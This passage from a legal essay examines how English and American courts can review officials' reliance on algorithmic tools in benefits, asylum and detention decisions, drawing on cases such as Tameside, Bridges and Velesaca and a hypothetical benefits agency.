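Some cases may have no agreed answer to score against. A missing payslip can settle whether a benefit claim was proper, but Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and a system cannot satisfy them all at once. An overseer who intervenes to prevent unfairness under one definition may cause it under another. Awareness of automation bias is also hard to measure, because someone can describe the bias correctly in a questionnaire and still succumb to it later.

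Leaving the standard open also creates problems. Small organisations may avoid useful tools because they can't tell whether they comply. Others could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Langer and colleagues note that European and international bodies are working on standards for oversight. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because standards of this kind were late.

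They suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money but might miss the worst cases. Reviewer A's checklist, for example, would not trigger a test, because every box is ticked and the result looks clear. It would be safer to choose offices for testing at random, and to test more often where a wrong decision does more harm or where officials almost never disagree with the tool. A low override rate would not prove anything by itself, but it is easy to check and can help decide where to test.

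The agency should do some of this testing before it adopts the tool, as Green proposed, because assessing the software alone would give the same result whether Reviewer A or Reviewer C handled the flags.

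## How courts can review an official's reliance on an algorithm

A claimant who loses a benefit can ask a court to review the decision under older rules of public law, which apply whether the official relied on software, a colleague or an outside expert. Claimants can use these rules now, even though the EU's AI Act will not impose its main duties on agencies until December 2027 and the safeguards in the UK's Article 22C do not cover decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved.

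In England, courts review officials' decisions through judicial review, in which the judge normally examines how an authority reached its decision and leaves the merits to the authority. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, sets out the main grounds in *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025). An official must follow a fair procedure, consider all the relevant matters and no others, and reach a result that a reasonable official could reach. The official must not surrender the decision to somebody else or to a rigid rule. In an earlier lecture, Sales (2025) predicted that judicial review would fill gaps in countries without a comprehensive AI law.

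### The Tameside case

The duty to inquire comes from a dispute about schools. In 1975 the council of Tameside, near Manchester, planned to abolish its five grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary approved the plan. In May 1976 another party won control of the council after campaigning to keep the grammar schools. The council then had until September to fill 240 selective places from about 3,000 children who were changing schools. It proposed to use school reports, records and interviews, but teachers' unions threatened not to cooperate.

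The Education Act 1944 allowed the education secretary to direct a council if he was "satisfied" that it was acting unreasonably. On 11 June he directed Tameside to carry out the original plan. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), the House of Lords held that the direction was unlawful.

Lord Wilberforce accepted that a court should not lightly override an opinion based on the advice of an expert department. But he said that if a judgment depends on certain facts, the court must ask whether those facts exist and whether the minister took them into account. Several of the department's claims, about staffing, building work and the planning of courses, had already failed during the litigation.

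Lord Diplock said the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". For example, the minister needed to know whether head teachers would keep refusing to help if he declined to stop the council. Nothing in his letter or in the evidence suggested that he had considered this.

Lawyers now cite the case mainly for the duty to gather information, although Lord Diplock based his conclusion on the minister's failure to ask the right question. Failing to ask the right question and failing to gather information often go together. In Robodebt, an official who asked only whether the software had averaged someone's income correctly would have had no reason to look for payslips.

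### How much inquiry is enough

Later courts have applied the duty cautiously. In *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014), the High Court rejected a challenge to the licence for exhuming Richard III's remains. The claimants had wanted a consultation on where to rebury him.

The court explained that an authority need only take reasonable steps to inform itself, and that the authority decides what to investigate and how thoroughly. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a judge may intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. This is a form of the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case, under which a court overturns a decision only if it is irrational.

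The standard is demanding, but claimants sometimes meet it. According to *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, they have succeeded in cases about planning, homelessness, tax and housing for asylum seekers, and the Supreme Court has recognised that the intensity of review varies with the context. The High Court also noted that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have all the relevant material. In *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, Kumar-Banerjee (2026) reads the recent case *R (AH and IS)* as imposing a heavier duty of inquiry for some decisions to detain migrants than lawyers had assumed.

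### Inquiring into the tool

These cases concerned facts about a person or a situation. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2 December 2026), Samiul Huq argued that the duty to inquire should extend to an AI system's suitability and reliability when the system materially influences a decision. (He is not the Aziz Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) How far the authority must inquire would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

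The invented benefits agency shows why reliance matters. Of its 170 flags, 53% are wrong, so nobody who knew this could rationally refuse a claim because of the flag alone. Reviewer A refuses claims on that basis, accepting every flag. If the agency never measured the error rate, it lacked a fact central to all of Reviewer A's refusals. Reviewer C decides from the claimant's documents and uses the flag mainly as a reason to open the file, so the agency could justify C's refusals while knowing much less about the tool. The agency could test the software once and give caseworkers the results, since it would make little sense for each of them to test it.

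An accurate algorithm may still be unsuitable for the decision an official has to make. For example, a child-protection score may predict very well whether the authorities will remove a child from home, but an official would be wrong to treat it as a prediction of harm.

The Home Office's asylum tools are a harder case. One uses generative AI to summarise an applicant's interview, and another searches information about the country the applicant fled. Neither proposes an outcome, but both affect which facts the official reads. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that 9% of the summaries in a pilot were inaccurate. The published information does not cover how the Home Office measured this, or whether the errors were inventions or omissions. For the search tool, the available evidence seems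 to be users' confidence, with 5% saying they were not confident in its accuracy. Green and Chen's experiments showed that confidence is a poor substitute for a test.

An authority could probably defend using summaries with a 9% error rate if officials always read the full interview too. The defence would be much weaker if the summary replaced the interview, because the law requires asylum officials to consider all the material facts.

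*Bridges* (2020) comes closest to a precedent for Huq's argument. In that case, the English Court of Appeal reviewed South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex, and the manufacturer would not reveal the training data. The court held that the force had therefore breached its duty under the Equality Act to consider discrimination. It did not accept that having officers check each match was enough, since people also misidentify faces. The case rested on that duty, however, so it does not establish that *Tameside* requires similar checks of a tool's general accuracy.

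### Craig's doubt about the standard

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, agrees that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig doubts the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests.

Huq replies that courts can keep the existing standard. The knowledge an authority needs to decide rationally depends on the circumstances, and an authority that relies heavily on a tool needs to know more about it. This fits earlier cases, in which courts varied the intensity of their review.

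Huq's answer works well against an authority that made no inquiries, but less well against one that made mediocre inquiries. Suppose the benefits agency relied on its supplier's test of 300 claims from another country. Many judges would have preferred a test on the agency's own claimants, but might hesitate to say that no reasonable agency could have been satisfied with this one. Under Craig's closer review, a judge could ask directly whether the test was good enough for a decision that might leave someone without an income. But judges would then have to assess statistical evidence, which Wisconsin's justices found difficult in *Loomis*.

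Few judgments show which approach courts will take. Tomlinson and Thomas, in *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, argue that this uncertainty is a risk because public bodies may adopt systems widely before finding out that the systems are unlawful.

### Surrendering the decision

An official with a legal power to decide must actually use it. In *Lavender* (1970), an English court overturned a housing minister's refusal to allow gravel extraction on farmland. His policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister had no objection, so he had in effect let a colleague decide. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the House of Lords held that an authority may have a general policy but must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

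Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) suggested in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that an official who follows software without reflection may breach the same rule. Over-reliance could also breach the duty to inquire, or lead the official to overlook a relevant consideration. They noted that courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

By this reasoning, the benefits agency could adopt a policy of normally following its tool, as long as its caseworkers would seriously consider a claimant's reasons for an exception. Reviewer A would not consider them seriously, but a long record of agreeing with the tool would not be enough to prove that.

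A court may ask little about how an official used software, as a Canadian case shows. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit complained that the immigration department had used software called Chinook. The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. It said the question was whether the decision was reasonable, with or without AI. This approach avoids cancelling a sound decision merely because the official used software, but it would also let an official's token review pass whenever the recorded reasons looked adequate.

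English law has long allowed civil servants to decide in a minister's name, on the understanding that the minister is accountable for their decisions. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, concludes that this doctrine of delegation faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms.

### The duty to give reasons

An official's reasons can show whether the official exercised any judgment, but English public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. As Sales explains, a statute may require them, courts usually require them for decisions that resemble a judge's, and fairness may require them elsewhere. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working" when he set minimum terms for life prisoners.

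Officials find it hard to give reasons for a decision when part of the reasoning took place in a system they do not understand. A caseworker who writes "the tool flagged this claim" is honest but gives the claimant nothing to answer. The caseworker could look through the file for a better reason after a complaint, but courts are reluctant to accept reasons that an authority produces only afterwards.

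American courts have dealt with the same problem through the constitutional right to due process. Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set individual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many people's budgets fell, and the notices they received did not adequately explain why. Without knowing the reason for a cut, a person cannot show that the state made a mistake about their needs. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from making such cuts without proper notice.

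### Arbitrary tools in the United States

The next year, a federal district judge in the Idaho case went further and examined the formula itself. The state had discarded most of its historical records as incomplete or unreliable, built the formula from the small part that remained, and did not test it regularly. The judge held that the formula was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, and ordered the state to improve both the formula and the process for contesting its results. Huq wants British courts to conduct a similar inquiry into reliability, although the American judge based his on a constitutional right.

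American courts weigh three things when deciding how much procedure the constitution requires: what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far further safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. A known error rate bears directly on the risk of error. If 53% of an agency's flags are wrong and checking bank statements would correct most of them, a claimant has a strong argument that the agency must check the statements before it stops payment.

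Federal agencies must also comply with the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions, so an agency may not have to explain every step of an algorithm. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Checking an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will return to court is harder than checking one thermometer against another, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have returned if released.

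The tool in the immigration detention litigation had a more obvious fault, because Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had removed "release" from the recommendations it could make. ICE uses the tool to score people it arrests on their risk of fleeing or endangering the public. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), people held by ICE's New York office alleged that the office had released almost no one since mid-2017. By their figures, the share of low-risk people it released had fallen from about 47% to 3%.

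A federal judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove this and issued a preliminary injunction, because the law required officers to assess each person individually. An officer still signed each decision, but a low score no longer made release a real possibility. The plaintiffs did not have to show that any single officer had failed to think. Their main evidence was the pattern across cases, which a person challenging only one decision would not have had.

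### What a court can see

Judges in an English judicial review usually work from documents, and seldom hear witnesses, admit expert evidence or order an authority to disclose its files. Instead, the authority has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain all the relevant facts. An agency that did not record what its caseworker read cannot fully explain it. Sales expects courts to need more expert evidence for automated systems, sometimes with cross-examination, and arrangements to keep commercial code confidential. These would make cases slower and more expensive.

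Software can also determine what gets into the record. American examiners who decide disability claims must use a program called eCAT, which guides them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation of the decision. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that if the screens leave no room for a legally permitted line of reasoning, the explanation will omit it, and a judge would assume the examiner chose to leave it out and have no reason to ask why.

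Talbert, a data scientist, gives one example in which the Social Security Administration changed its eCAT software so that examiners could no longer use a particular rule to direct a decision. The change was meant to stop them from using the rule inadvertently, so it may have prevented mistakes rather than legitimate reasoning. But it shows that an agency can change how thousands of officials apply a regulation without amending it. Talbert proposes that agencies disclose such design choices, and that they consult the public about major changes if the software is mandatory, limits reasoning that the law permits in decisions about important interests, and produces the record that courts review.

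An Arkansas case supports treating some software as a rule. Nurses there had used their judgment to set how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people received, until the state adopted an algorithm to assign the hours. In *Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order halting the algorithm's use because the agency had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. The patients could sue because they had noticed their hours falling and learned why.

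The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. Open Rights Group understands that the Home Office does not tell asylum applicants about its two tools or show them the output. A benefit claimant whose refusal letter mentions only "unverified income" will argue about income and never ask about the algorithm's flag. Claimants in England must also apply for judicial review promptly, and normally within three months, which may pass before anyone discovers that a tool was used.

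*Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State* predicts that claimants will increasingly try to use data protection law to find out more. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, suggest that agencies set aside a random sample of cases in advance for officials to decide without the algorithm. A court could then compare those decisions with the assisted ones, instead of trying to reconstruct what one official was thinking.

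### What a successful claimant gets

The usual remedy for an unlawful process is a new decision. An English court can cancel the old one with a quashing order, or declare that the authority acted unlawfully, but it does not normally make the new decision itself. A breach of public law does not by itself entitle anyone to damages.

The ruling settled the matter in favour of Tameside's council because the power to choose belonged to the council. Afterwards, the education secretary told Parliament that his direction no longer stood and that the council could decide what to do (Hansard, 1976). A benefit claimant who wins in court, however, goes back to the agency that refused the claim.

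After a court finds a fault in how an official decided a claim, the agency may lawfully refuse the claim again. A second official who reads the documents, considers the claimant's account and gives proper reasons may reach the same result. In *Bridges* the court only made a declaration, and South Wales Police returned to using live facial recognition after further testing. The order in *Velesaca* required ICE to make individual decisions but did not require it to release everyone.

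Sometimes a court finds an error but does not order a new decision. English judges have long had some discretion to refuse a remedy. *Crisis Relief?* examines this discretion in homelessness cases, where public services are short of resources. Since 2015, judges must generally refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. This rule spares an authority from repeating work needlessly, but also gives it a reason to claim that the algorithm made no difference, as the judge in *Loomis* said of the sentence he imposed.

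Suppose a court cancels all 170 of Reviewer A's refusals and the benefits agency gives the files to Reviewer C, who still refuses 36 people with proper claims. Because Reviewer C would have read their files, these people might have no further complaint about the process. They would need an appeal in which somebody re-examines the facts. British claimants can usually appeal a benefit refusal to a tribunal, which can replace the agency's decision with its own.
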